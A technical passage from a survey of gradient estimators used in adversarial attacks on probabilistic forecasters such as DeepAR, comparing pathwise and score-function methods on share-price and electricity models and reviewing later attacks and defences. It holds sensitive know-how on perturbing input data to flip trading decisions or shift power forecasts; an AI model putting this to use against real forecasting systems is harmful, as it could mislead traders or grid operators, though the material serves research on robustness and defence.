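$J_i$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives that maps a small change in one hidden state to the change in the next. The change in the hidden state on day ten is the product $J_9 J_8 \cdots J_1$ times the change in $h_1$. Each path has its own noise and therefore its own Jacobians. The score-function estimator treats the sampled prices as constants, so it uses only the $\partial h/\partial h_i$ part of $J_i$.

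### The algorithm and its memory cost

One gradient estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw a standard normal number for every time step of each of the $L$ paths.
2. Run the forecaster on $x+\delta$ and compute each $y_i$ from the formula above, without cutting its link to $\delta$.
3. Compute the statistic for each path and take the average.
4. Backpropagate from the average to $\delta$.

The second step is easy to get wrong because the score-function estimator requires the opposite, treating the samples as constants. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, `rsample` lets gradients pass through the samples to the distribution's parameters, while `sample` blocks them.

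Backpropagation works through each path in reverse and needs the intermediate results of every time step. According to *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), a sequence of $N$ steps needs $N$ times the memory of a forward pass, or $\sqrt{N}$ times with checkpointing, which stores only some of the states and recomputes the rest when needed. For a simulation of 10,000 steps, checkpointing means storing on the order of 100 states at a time. For the autoregressive forecaster, the score-function estimator needs about as much memory, since it backpropagates through the same chain of hidden states.

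The attacker could instead use forward mode, which computes the derivatives alongside the simulation and requires no stored history. But the computation it needs grows with the number of inputs, as *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains. For the share-price model, it would take roughly 241 times as much computation as a plain forecast, so backpropagation is the better choice unless memory runs out.

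### What the model and the statistic must allow

The attacker must be able to differentiate both the sampling procedure and the statistic, which rules out a trading program whose code is secret. But the attacker doesn't need the density of the outputs, so the estimator also works for generators that turn noise into outputs without providing a density.

The statistic must also be continuous. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) prove in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that the estimator is unbiased for simulated systems with Gaussian noise if the cost is continuously differentiable and the dynamics are locally Lipschitz, meaning that nearby states never lead to disproportionately different next states. An isolated kink in the statistic, such as the point where an option starts to pay, is harmless because a sample almost never lands exactly on it. But the indicator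 for a sell order jumps at its threshold and has a slope of zero on either side, so the pathwise estimate is zero for almost every sample, even when the true gradient is not.

The pathwise estimator can be unbiased where the score-function estimator is biased. For example, the score-function estimate has the wrong sign for the uniform distribution on $[0,\theta]$. Writing the sample as $y = \theta\eta$, with $\eta$ uniform between 0 and 1, gives the pathwise estimate $\eta$. Its mean is the correct $1/2$ because the sample moves with the edge of the range.

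Dang-Nhu and colleagues note that their formula carries over to any distribution defined by a location and a scale, such as the Laplace or logistic distribution. Others, such as the gamma distribution, have no convenient formula of this kind, but the attacker may still be able to differentiate a sample. Let $F(y;\theta)$ be the probability of an output below $y$. Holding this probability fixed while $\theta$ changes gives

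$$\frac{dy}{d\theta} = -\frac{\partial F/\partial\theta}{q(y;\theta)}.$$

The attacker can then draw samples by any method and use this formula only for the derivative. Mohamed and colleagues list the gamma, beta and Student's $t$ distributions among those it works for. In the uniform example, $F = y/\theta$ and $q = 1/\theta$, so the derivative is $y/\theta = \eta$, as before.

### Why the estimates are usually less noisy

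Unlike the score-function estimator, the pathwise estimator uses the slope of the model and the statistic at each sample, so its variance comes only from differences in slope between samples. In the example of tomorrow's price, every sample gives a derivative of 1 with respect to the mean, so the variance is 0, compared with 2 for the score-function estimator with its best baseline.

In the toy forecaster, the gap between the two estimators' variances widens as $u$ grows. At $u = 10$, the pathwise estimator still has a variance of 4, while the score-function estimator has a variance of 11,416 without a baseline and 807 with the best constant baseline.

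Irrelevant draws also contribute nothing to the pathwise estimator, because the derivative of the statistic with respect to them is zero. The attacker therefore does not need to drop any terms by hand.

Mohamed and colleagues give a more general bound. Suppose the samples are Gaussian and a change in their values never changes the statistic by more than $K$ times the size of that change. Then the variance of the estimated gradient with respect to their means is at most of order $K^2$, however many means there are. So if $K$ is small, the variance stays low even when an attacker alters hundreds of inputs.

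### A rapidly varying statistic

The bound also suggests when the pathwise estimator will do badly. Take the statistic $\chi(y) = \sin(ky)$, where $y$ is Gaussian with mean $u$ and variance 1. A larger $k$ makes the sine wave steeper without making it any taller. The pathwise estimate is $k\cos(ky)$. For large $k$ the squared cosine averages about one half, so the variance is about $k^2/2$. The score-function estimate is $\sin(ky)\,(y-u)$. Since the sine never exceeds 1 in size, the variance of this estimate stays below 1. At $u = 0$ the exact values are:

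| $k$ | True gradient | Pathwise variance | Score-function variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.006 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | about 0 | 50 | 0.50 |

The ranking reverses at a value of $k$ only slightly above 1. By $k = 5$ neither estimator is of much use, because the true gradient is almost zero. But the pathwise estimator can still have the higher variance when the wave is added to a trend that gives a useful gradient. For $\chi(y) = y + \sin(5y)$ at $u = 0$, the true gradient is almost exactly 1. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,250 samples with the pathwise estimator and 250 with the score-function estimator.

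Metz and colleagues plotted a similar example, a shallow parabola plus a sine wave, smoothed by Gaussian noise. As the wave's frequency rose, the variance of the pathwise gradient kept growing, while the variance of an estimator using only function values stayed roughly constant.

### Long and chaotic forecasts

Even a simple statistic, such as the price on the last day, can vary just as rapidly with the noise and the input if the forecast has many steps. The pathwise estimate contains a product of Jacobians, one for each step. If each step multiplies a small change by 1.5, the change grows by a factor of 58 in ten steps and about 17,000 in 24. If each step multiplies it by 0.7, less than 3% remains after ten steps.

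A derivative can be large without being noisy. In a linear model, every path has the same Jacobians, so the derivative has no variance, however large it becomes. The estimate becomes noisy when the derivative differs between paths. Suppose each step doubles a small change but reverses its sign on a random half of the paths. After ten steps, each path has a derivative of $+1{,}024$ or $-1{,}024$. The average is zero and the variance is about a million, so a standard error of 1 would require about a million paths. Chaotic systems behave similarly, because tiny changes to the starting point lead to very different outcomes.

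Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, found an extreme case in a standard control problem where a cart moves back and forth to swing a pole upright. Their program learned a probabilistic model of the cart and used 1,000 simulated trajectories to estimate how the expected cost changed with the controller's parameters. They shifted those parameters along a straight line and recomputed the gradient at each point. The pathwise estimates were accurate at one end of the line, but at the other their variance was about 400,000 times larger, and the researchers calculated that an accurate estimate there would take around 400 million trajectories.

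The true gradient did not explode. The score-function estimates stayed accurate along the whole line and agreed with slopes measured between well-separated points, which is good evidence that the expected cost was smooth. Episodes in the control experiments lasted three seconds, with ten decisions per second, so the pathwise estimator can fail even when the forecast isn't very long.

Parmas and colleagues also ran the complete learning procedure 100 times at each of several noise levels, using 300 simulated trajectories per gradient. In one version of the task, the controller learned to swing up the pole in these proportions of runs:

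| Noise variance, relative to the standard setting | Pathwise | Score-function | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| 1 | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| 9 | 44% | 86% | 83% |
| 16 | 11% | 45% | 40% |

The pathwise estimator did better only at the lowest noise level. On a second task, balancing a unicycle, it succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 47% for the score-function estimator. Neither estimator is always better, even within one paper.

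In the same experiments, reusing one set of noise draws for every gradient step reduced the pathwise success rate from 74% to 23% on the cart task at standard noise, and from 80% to 39% on the unicycle. Reusing the draws makes the sample average an ordinary function with an exact gradient, but the attacker might find a perturbation that works only for those draws. An attacker who reuses them should at least check the perturbation on new ones.

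Metz and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot. The cost averaged over the robot's random actions was smooth, but the variance of its pathwise gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. They traced the growth to Jacobians with eigenvalues above 1, which stretch small changes in some directions. When they multiplied the controller's initial weights by 0.01, most of the eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient no longer exploded.

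Suh and colleagues tested a case closer to an attack, because they differentiated with respect to the starting position of the system. For a double pendulum, a classic chaotic system, the pathwise variance overtook the score-function variance as the simulation grew longer. They also proved that the score-function variance in control problems has an upper bound that grows only in proportion to the number of steps and does not depend on the derivatives of the simulated system. The variance can still be large when attacking a recurrent forecaster, because the score there contains products of $\partial h/\partial h_i$, which can explode too.

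It is unclear how often this affects real attacks on forecasters, because all these experiments concern physical systems and most differentiate with respect to a controller's parameters. The problem may be milder for Dang-Nhu and colleagues' forecaster, which predicts only ten or 24 steps and is an LSTM, a recurrent network that, as Metz and colleagues point out, was designed to avoid exponential sensitivity to its hidden state. But the LSTM design does not control the feedback through the sampled values, and a perturbation could push a stable model into a less stable region, much as the shift in parameters did for the cart.

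Truncation and clipping, two common remedies for exploding gradients, both introduce bias. Truncation stops backpropagation after a fixed number of steps, which drops the longest products of Jacobians. Clipping limits the size of the gradient. When Metz and colleagues trained the four-legged robot over 400 steps, truncation produced a walking robot only for a narrow range of truncation lengths, and no clipping setting they tried worked. Truncation is also a problem for an attacker because it may remove the link between the past prices and a distant forecast.

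### Combining the two estimators

Both estimators are unbiased under the right conditions, so any weighted average of them is unbiased too:

$$\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_{\text{path}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_{\text{score}}.$$

If their errors are uncorrelated, the variance is lowest when each weight is proportional to the inverse of that estimator's variance:

$$\alpha = \frac{V_{\text{score}}}{V_{\text{score}} + V_{\text{path}}}.$$

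In the toy forecaster at $u = 1$, the pathwise estimator has a variance of 4, and the score-function estimator has a variance of 15 with its best baseline, which is also 4. Their errors are uncorrelated even when both use the same samples, and the combination has a variance of 3.2. If the baseline is instead the expected statistic, 2, the errors are correlated, and the formula gives a combination with a variance of 4.5, which is worse than the pathwise estimator alone. Combining therefore adds little when one estimator is already much better. It mainly helps an attacker who doesn't know which estimator will fail.

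Parmas and colleagues' total propagation algorithm works backwards from the end of the forecast. At each time step, it computes both estimates of the gradient, combines them with inverse-variance weights and passes the result to the previous step. The algorithm can use pathwise derivatives over short stretches where they are accurate, without multiplying Jacobians along the whole path. Where the full pathwise gradient had over a million times the variance of the alternatives, using pathwise derivatives over short stretches still reduced the variance by 10–50% when there were 250 trajectories or fewer. The "Combined" column above shows results for this method, which also succeeded in 94% of the unicycle runs.

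The weights depend on variances that the attacker must estimate from the same few samples, and these estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a pathwise derivative is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise 0, as might happen if the statistic has a very steep section. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 99. But there is a 61% chance that all 50 samples give 0. The estimated variance is then also 0, and the formula puts all the weight on the pathwise estimate, which is wrong. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. To guard against it, they reduce $\alpha$ whenever the combined estimate would differ too much from the score-function estimate.

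In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) retested this safeguard and found that its tolerance needed retuning for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. They propose a simpler check, which uses only the score-function estimate if the statistic varies a lot between samples but its slope hardly does, because the samples have probably missed a jump or steep section. This check worked with a single setting on all the tasks with collisions and friction.

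On simulated robots, however, they found little need for such a check. Even with ground contacts 10 to 50 times stiffer than in earlier work, plain inverse-variance weighting did as well as Suh and colleagues' method, and weighting each time step separately did best on the two walking and hopping robots. They conclude that variance was the main obstacle there and bias a minor one. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) also reports that the pathwise gradient becomes highly variable as simulated contacts become more realistic. For a forecaster with smooth Gaussian steps, an attacker should probably worry about variance first, unless the statistic itself has a jump.

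### Measure-valued gradients

A third unbiased estimator splits the derivative of the density into its positive and negative parts. Each part is a constant times a proper density, so the attacker can sample from both and subtract. For a Gaussian with mean $u$ and variance 1, this means drawing a random distance $w$ with density $w\,e^{-w^2/2}$ and computing

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\big(\chi(u+w) - \chi(u-w)\big).$$

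The method works even if the statistic has jumps, and its variance is often low. In the toy forecaster at $u = 1$, the variance is about 1.1 if both evaluations share the same $w$ and $\eta_2$. But Mohamed and colleagues note that the method needs two evaluations of the statistic for every parameter of the distribution. A ten-day Gaussian forecast has ten means and ten standard deviations, so each sampled path would require 40 evaluations, most of them with a new simulation of the remaining days. A model that samples an image with 100,000 pixel values would require too many evaluations to be practical, whereas backpropagation computes the pathwise gradient for all the inputs in a single pass.

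## Comparing the two estimators on stock and electricity forecasts

In 2020, Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested both estimators in the same attack on the same forecasters, which seems to have been the first direct comparison of this kind. The pathwise estimator did better on share prices and electricity use. However, several of their choices favoured it, so the size of its advantage may not carry over to other attacks.

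### Two forecasters and one attack

The share-price data cover S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2000. The model takes 241 consecutive daily prices and forecasts the next ten. The researchers trained it on three years of data, tested it on the fourth, and then repeated the process, moving forward a year each time. This gave eight test years, from 1993 to 2000, and about a million test sequences. The model is tiny by current standards, with a single LSTM layer of 25 hidden units. It works with daily returns, but the attacker can alter the prices themselves because the conversion from prices to returns is differentiable.

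The electricity data are hourly readings from 370 households. The model reads one week (168 hours) and forecasts the next 24 hours. The researchers reused a DeepAR model that other programmers had trained, which has three LSTM layers of 40 units each. They attacked 2,590 sequences from September 2014.

Like the share-price attacks, the electricity attacks take 1,000 gradient steps with $L = 50$ sampled paths per step. But they cover 18 penalty weights $c$, from 0.1 to 300, instead of nine, so each attack uses 900,000 sampled paths. Attacking one share-price model over one test year took about 24 hours on a single graphics card.

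For share prices, the size of a perturbation depends on relative changes:

$$\|\delta\|_x = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{x_i}\right)^2}.$$

The attacker can spend the limit $\varepsilon$ on one large change or spread it over many small ones:

| Limit $\varepsilon$ | One value changed | 10 values changed equally | 100 values changed equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 1.6% | 0.51% | 0.16% |
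| 0.1 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 32% | 10% |

The first two rows show the perturbation sizes that matter for share prices. The electricity attacks used limits up to about 1.0. If the researchers measured those perturbations in the same way, a limit of 1.0 would let the attacker change all 168 readings by 7.7% each, which is no longer subtle.

### Changing buy and sell decisions

The first experiment turns forecasts into trading decisions. The program estimates each stock's expected return and a 95% confidence interval, which reflects only the sampling error and shrinks as the number of samples grows. The threshold is the average return of all stocks. The decision is to buy if the whole interval is above the threshold and to sell if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the stock counts as uncertain. The attacker tries to turn buy and uncertain decisions into sell decisions, and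 sell and uncertain decisions into buy decisions. The target expected return is three percentage points below the threshold for a sell decision and three points above it for a buy decision.

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the pathwise attack succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack. In their conference slides, Dang-Nhu and colleagues give a 90% success rate for perturbations of this size, which would put the score-function attack at roughly three-quarters. The weaker estimator still produces a working attack, but someone who tested the model only with it would conclude that about a quarter of the decisions were safe, when the true figure is 10% or less.

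### Making a trading strategy lose money

The second experiment attacks a strategy that buys the $k$ stocks with the highest predicted ten-day return and sells short the $k$ with the lowest, betting that their prices will fall. With $k = 10$ and no attack, the strategy earned about 1% per ten-day trade.

The attacker wants to reverse the model's ranking. For each stock, the target is

$$t = \tau - 0.1\,\big(\chi(\tilde y) - \tau\big),$$

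where $\tau$ is the buy/sell threshold and $\tilde y$ is the actual sequence of future prices. If a stock will really return 10 percentage points more than the threshold, the attacker aims for a prediction 1 point below it. The factor of 0.1 keeps the targets within the range that the model normally predicts.

The pathwise estimator was again clearly better. At $\varepsilon = 0.016$, its perturbations were enough to make the strategy lose money, and at the larger size the daily loss was 13%, according to the slides. These losses probably overstate the danger, because the attacker has to know the actual future prices to set the targets, and someone who knew those would have easier ways to make money. The experiment also assumes that altering past prices does not affect future ones, which would be false for a trader who moved the market by buying and selling.

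### Lowering and raising electricity forecasts

In the electricity experiment, the attacker tries to move the forecast for hour 18 up or down by 50%. At $\varepsilon = 1.0$, the pathwise attack lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the sequences, and the score-function attack was weaker. Raising the forecast was harder than lowering it. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the median change was about 15% upwards and 20% downwards. Dang-Nhu and colleagues suspect the data causes this difference, since they didn't see it for share prices.

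Part of the effect can be produced without a gradient. The model divides each input by its average and multiplies the forecast by the same number, so cutting every reading by 7.7% also cuts the forecast by 7.7%. For most sequences, the gradient-based attack had at least 2.6 times the effect with a perturbation of the same size. In the published examples, it also left the first few hours of the forecast almost unchanged, so an operator who compared only those hours with real consumption would see nothing wrong.

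### Why 50 samples per step can be enough

The attack used far fewer samples per step than the share-price model needs for a good forecast. Dang-Nhu and colleagues found that forecasts kept improving up to about 10,000 samples. On a score for probabilistic forecasts where lower is better, the ten-day return forecast scored 1.995 with one sample, 1.012 with 100 and 1.002 with 10,000. Even the small last improvement matters because the trading strategy depends on small differences in expected return between stocks. The strategy needed at least 1,000 samples to match an ordinary LSTM that predicts a single value. The electricity model uses only 200 samples, probably because its data are less noisy.

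With 10,000 samples, the confidence interval for a stock's expected return is about 0.01 wide. With 50 samples it would be about 0.14 wide, which is too wide to tell a buy from a sell when the attacker aims only 0.03 beyond the threshold.

A gradient step can tolerate much more noise because later steps can correct it. Suppose the attacker adjusts a single number $u$ to minimise $\tfrac12(u-u^\star)^2$, where $u^\star$ is the best value. Each gradient estimate is $u - u^\star$ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.01$, each step moves $u$ by only 1% of the estimated gradient, and the effect of any one error fades by 1% per step. Once the attack settles down, the variance of $u$ is

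$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha} = \frac{1}{199}.$$

The averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 0.07, the same as if the attacker had averaged 199 separate estimates. At 50 samples each, those estimates would take 9,950 samples, close to the number needed for one good forecast. The averaging works only if the errors have a mean of zero and the perturbation changes slowly enough that recent gradients are still relevant.

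The choice of $L$ is therefore a trade-off. For a fixed total number of samples, a small $L$ allows more steps and faster early progress, but the noise keeps the perturbation moving around the optimum. A large $L$ lets the attack settle closer to the optimum but uses up the samples in fewer steps. Dang-Nhu and colleagues saw this trade-off when they plotted the attack loss against the total number of samples for several values of $L$, with $c$ fixed at 1,000, and they chose $L = 50$ as a compromise. An attacker could also start with few samples per step and increase the number towards the end. Either way, the attacker needs to check the final perturbation with thousands of fresh samples, because the check is itself a forecast and no later steps will correct its errors.

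Noise can also slow the attack by shrinking its useful steps. The attacks on share-price forecasts used RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the noise is ten times as large as the true gradient, the average step in the right direction shrinks to about a tenth of its usual length. With a limit of 1,000 steps, a score-function attack may stop before it succeeds. The experiments therefore show which estimator works better for a given amount of computation, and the gap might narrow if both attacks ran for longer.

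### How fair was the comparison?

The attacked statistics suit the pathwise estimator well. The expected return and the consumption at hour 18 are linear in the sampled values, so the statistic's slope is the same on every path. Suppose a model draws ten independent daily returns with a common mean, and the attacker wants the gradient of their expected sum with respect to that mean. The pathwise estimate is exact for every sample, while a score-function estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of 20% of the true gradient. Dang-Nhu and colleagues also measured how well the model forecasts whether a sell order will go through, but they did not attack that statistic. The pathwise estimator would have failed on it because the statistic jumps from 0 to 1.

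The missing baseline hurts the score-function estimator mainly on electricity. If the daily returns in the same example have a mean of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 2%, leaving out the baseline increases the variance by less than 1%. For electricity, suppose the forecast for one hour is Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to 10% of its mean. With 50 samples and no baseline, the score-function estimate of the gradient with respect to the mean has a standard error of 143% of the true value. Subtracting the expected consumption as a baseline reduces it to 20%. If the electricity attack followed the published formula, the missing baseline could explain much of the gap between the two estimators on electricity. Rerunning the attack with a baseline would be an easy way to check.

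Short forecasts also help the pathwise estimator, because its derivatives have fewer steps over which to explode. They help the score-function estimator less, since its variance usually grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

The Gaussian steps make the pathwise estimator easy to apply but don't particularly disadvantage the score-function estimator. DeepAR can also forecast counts, such as the number of items sold, but the simple pathwise formula is not available for them.

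The researchers report the test used to choose $L = 50$ only for the pathwise estimator. The score-function attack might have done better with more samples per step and fewer steps.

All of these choices favour the pathwise estimator to some degree, but the share-price result still looks sound. The baseline hardly matters there, and in theory the pathwise estimator should have a clear advantage for a smooth statistic over ten days. The electricity result is weaker evidence because it may reflect the baseline more than the difference between the estimators.

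### Attacks through other time series

Later papers on probabilistic forecasters adopted the pathwise estimator. Yoon and colleagues used it to test two defences for DeepAR on data that included exchange rates and road traffic. One defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and pools the resulting forecasts. It usually reduced the error under moderate and strong attacks, but sometimes increased it slightly under weak ones. The other defence, adding noise to the training data, helped against attacks of every size. It also tended to improve forecasts when there was no attack, which surprised the researchers.

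Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, asked whether an attacker can change the forecast for one series without touching its history. For example, an attacker might alter one household's past consumption to change the forecast for another. They attacked DeepVAR, which extends DeepAR to several related series, in this case ten. The objective is still the squared distance between an expected statistic and a target, and they cite Dang-Nhu and colleagues for the pathwise gradient.

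The attacker may alter at most $\kappa$ series and may not alter the target series. Trying every combination of series would be too expensive, so the first version of the attack uses a shortcut:

1. Run projected gradient descent with every series open to change.
2. Add up the absolute changes in each series other than the target.
3. Keep the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals and undo all the other changes.

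On electricity data, altering one of the nine other households increased the average forecast error by 20%, and altering five increased it by 102%. The perturbations were large, since each value could change by up to half of the largest past observation. The results varied a lot. When one household was altered, the error rose from 0.285 (with an error bar of about 0.17) to 0.341 (about 0.21).

On road-traffic data, altering one or three series slightly reduced the error, from 0.228 to 0.219 and 0.215 respectively. The error doubled, to 0.464, only when the attacker could alter all the other series. The shortcut may partly explain why the smaller attacks did no harm, since the attacker optimises all the changes together and the few that remain may do little by themselves. Moving a forecast towards the attacker's target can also bring it closer to the truth if the original forecast was wrong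 in the other direction.

The second version of the attack draws its perturbation at random. For each series, the attacker learns a probability of altering it and a Gaussian distribution for the changes, which adds a second expectation around the first. When the attack altered five series on average, the forecast error on the electricity data rose from 0.29 to 0.91.

Liu and colleagues describe this version as entirely differentiable and use the pathwise estimator again. However, their formula compares a random number with a threshold to determine whether a series is altered. The result jumps between 0 and 1, so its pathwise derivative with respect to the probability is zero for almost every draw. Followed literally, the formula would train the sizes of the changes but leave the probabilities at their initial values. In the published algorithm, Liu and colleagues specify only that both are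 updated with a first-order method. The attack evidently works, but it is unclear how much it learns about which series to alter.

The researchers also trained a forecaster against a learned version of the random attack. When the attacker could change every other traffic series, this training reduced the error under the first attack from 0.464 to 0.197. The results on electricity were mixed. When the random attack altered three series, the defended model had an error of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for the undefended one.

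They also computed a perturbation for one household using a DeepAR model that uses only that household's data, then tested it on DeepVAR. The error for the target household rose from 0.288 to 0.322, compared with 0.390 when they computed the perturbation on DeepVAR itself. So an attacker does much better with gradients from the full model, which can reflect the links between series.

### More recent attacks on point forecasts

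Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 aim at a point forecast (a single predicted sequence), so they avoid the choice between the two estimators. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) attacks six large pretrained forecasters, including Chronos and TimesFM. The attacker creates a target sequence by scaling or flipping the model's original forecast, adding a drift to it or shifting a few dates, then uses projected gradient descent to bring the prediction closer to that target. The objective contains no expectation over samples, although some of the tested models can produce a distribution. *Fre-CW* (2025) also steers a single predicted sequence towards a chosen target.

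*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) does use a measure of uncertainty, but only to decide when to attack. Its model predicts power consumption one step ahead, along with an interval that should contain the true value. The attacker waits until this interval is unusually wide, then applies a standard gradient attack to the point forecast. The paper describes these as the moments when the model is most confident, although a wide interval normally indicates low confidence. The reported increase in error, up to 2.42 times, may therefore come partly from picking moments that are already hard to forecast.

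*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for energy forecasters against attackers who have no access to gradients and can only send inputs and observe the forecasts. Attacks on diffusion models for weather do have to differentiate through a sampling process, but one much longer than that of a ten-day share forecast.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* attacks only point forecasts, but it identifies a problem that also affects the 2020 experiments. A forecaster that runs every day reads overlapping stretches of history, so the same past price appears in many inputs. In the share-price experiments, it could appear in up to 241 inputs for the same stock. Most attacks perturb each input separately and may give that price a different false value each time. A trader manipulating the market can set only one closing price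 per day, so the success rates reported for those experiments are probably too high for such an attacker. The 2026 paper solves the problem by combining the gradients from all inputs that contain a given date into one shared change. The same approach would work for an expected statistic, because a sum of unbiased gradient estimates is also unbiased.

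## Thresholds, categories and mixtures, where samples cannot be differentiated

Many natural targets for an attack change in jumps. An order to sell at a set price either goes through or doesn't, and a sales forecaster predicts whole numbers of items. A small change to the input then shifts the probability of each outcome smoothly but leaves almost every sample unchanged. The pathwise estimator differentiates individual samples, so it misses some or all of the effect.

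### A probability whose samples have no slope

Suppose tomorrow's price is $y = u + \eta$, with $\eta$ standard normal, and the statistic is 1 if the price reaches a threshold $\pi$ and 0 otherwise. The expected statistic is the probability $\Phi(u-\pi)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Its gradient with respect to $u$ is the standard normal density at $u-\pi$. For $u = 1$ and $\pi = 2$, the probability is 0.159 and the gradient is 0.242.

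The pathwise estimate is 0 for every sample, because the statistic is flat on both sides of the threshold. The score-function estimate is $\eta$ when the price reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.242, the correct gradient, and its variance is about 0.34 per sample. Subtracting the expected statistic as a baseline lowers the variance to about 0.24.

If $u$ rises by 0.01 and the noise stays the same, about 24 samples in 10,000 cross the threshold. Each has a slope of $1/0.01 = 100$, so the average slope is 0.24. With a step of 0.001, a tenth as many samples cross, each with a slope of 1,000, and the average is still 0.24. The whole effect comes from a few samples that become rarer and steeper as the step shrinks. The pathwise estimate misses this effect because it differentiates each sample first, which shrinks the step to zero before averaging, and by then no samples cross.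 The gradient and the expectation can't be exchanged here because no single bound with a finite average covers all these slopes.

An attacker who follows the zero gradient never changes the input, so the model looks perfectly robust. This failure is easy to notice, but if the statistic also has a smooth part, the pathwise estimate looks reasonable and is still wrong. *Diagonalisation SGD* (Wagner, Khajwal and Ong, 2024) gives the example of $-y^2/2$ plus a bonus of 1 when $y \ge 0$. The pathwise gradient is $-u$ on average, so an attacker trying to maximise the expected value would stop at $u = 0$, although the true maximum is at about $u = 0.37$.

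The score-function estimator works poorly when the event is rare. With the threshold at 5 instead of 2, the probability of reaching it is about 3 in 100,000, so 99.8% of 50-sample batches contain no crossing and give an estimate of 0.

### Replacing the step with a sigmoid

One repair is to replace the step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$\chi_\tau(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y-\pi)/\tau}}.$$

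The width $\tau$ controls how gradual the rise is. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) proposed this for programs with if-statements. The pathwise estimator is unbiased for the smoothed statistic but not for the original one. For $u = 1$ and $\pi = 2$, where the true gradient is 0.242, it gives:

| Width $\tau$ | Average estimate | Bias | Variance per sample |
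|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.178 | −0.064 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | −0.017 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 0.241 | −0.001 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.242 | −0.0001 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.242 | about 0 | 4.0 |

The variance grows like $1/\tau$. Only samples within a few widths of the threshold have a noticeable slope. Their share is proportional to $\tau$ and their slopes to $1/\tau$, so the average squared slope is proportional to $\tau \times 1/\tau^2 = 1/\tau$. Here it approaches $0.040/\tau$. The bias usually falls like $\tau^2$, but it falls faster in this example because the normal density has no curvature one standard deviation from its mean.

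Wagner and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of programs, the smoothed gradient converges to the true one as the width $\tau$ shrinks, and its average square is at most a constant divided by $\tau$. If conditions are nested, so that one threshold determines whether another is reached, the bound is a constant divided by $\tau^\ell$ for $\ell$ levels of nesting.

With 50 samples and $\tau = 0.5$, the typical error of the smoothed estimate is 0.03, compared with 0.07 for the score-function estimator with the expected statistic as its baseline. But over hundreds of gradient steps the noise averages out and the smoothed estimate's bias does not, so it makes sense to start with a wide sigmoid and narrow it during the attack. A wide sigmoid also gives the attacker a direction when no sample reaches the threshold.

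Wagner and colleagues shrink the width in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ at step $k$ for programs without nesting, and prove that the procedure approaches a point where the true gradient is zero. They tested it by fitting Bayesian models, including a thermostat model with 80 if-statements, using 10,000 steps with 16 samples each. Higher scores mean a better fit. In one setting, the shrinking width reached −84, while a fixed width reached −425. The uncorrected pathwise estimator ended at about −707,000 and the score-function estimator at −2.6 million. The choice of width still mattered, because a slightly wider schedule ended at −15,476.

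For a sell order that can go through on any of several days, the attacker can apply the sigmoid to the highest sampled price. The maximum has kinks but is continuous, so the pathwise estimator still applies.

### Integrating out the last draw

A second repair introduces no bias. Suppose the statistic is whether the price on the last day, $y_h$, reaches $\pi$. Once the forecaster has drawn all the earlier prices, $y_h$ is Gaussian with a known mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$. The attacker can therefore skip the last draw and replace the indicator with its exact conditional probability:

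$$\Pr(y_h \ge \pi \mid y_1,\dots,y_{h-1}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h-\pi}{\sigma_h}\right).$$

This is a smooth function of the earlier prices and the input, so the pathwise estimator works on it. Mohamed and colleagues trace this approach, called smoothed perturbation analysis, to Gong and Ho in 1987. In the one-day example, no randomness is left, so every estimate is exactly 0.242.

The benefit shrinks over longer forecasts. Suppose the price changes by $u + \eta_i$ each day for ten days, and the threshold equals the expected final price. The true gradient with respect to $u$ is 1.26. Integrating out the last day gives a variance of 2.1 per sample, compared with 0.9 for the score-function estimator with the expected statistic as a baseline. The last draw smooths the threshold over a width of 1, which is narrow compared with the final price's standard deviation of 3.2.

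The method also doesn't remove every jump when the price can reach the threshold on any day, because the conditional probability jumps to 1 if an earlier price crosses it. The same problem arises for barrier options, whose existence depends on the price crossing a set level. Dang-Nhu and colleagues mention these options as an application of their forecaster. For them, the attacker can use the score-function estimator or a sigmoid.

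### Forecasters that sample categories

Some forecasters divide the range of possible values into bins and sample a bin for each future date. Let $p_k$ be the probability of bin $k$ and $v_k$ its value. For a single date, the attacker can compute the gradient without sampling, as the finite sum $\sum_k \chi(v_k)\,\nabla_\delta\,p_k$. But with 1,000 bins and ten dates, there are $10^{30}$ possible paths, too many to enumerate.

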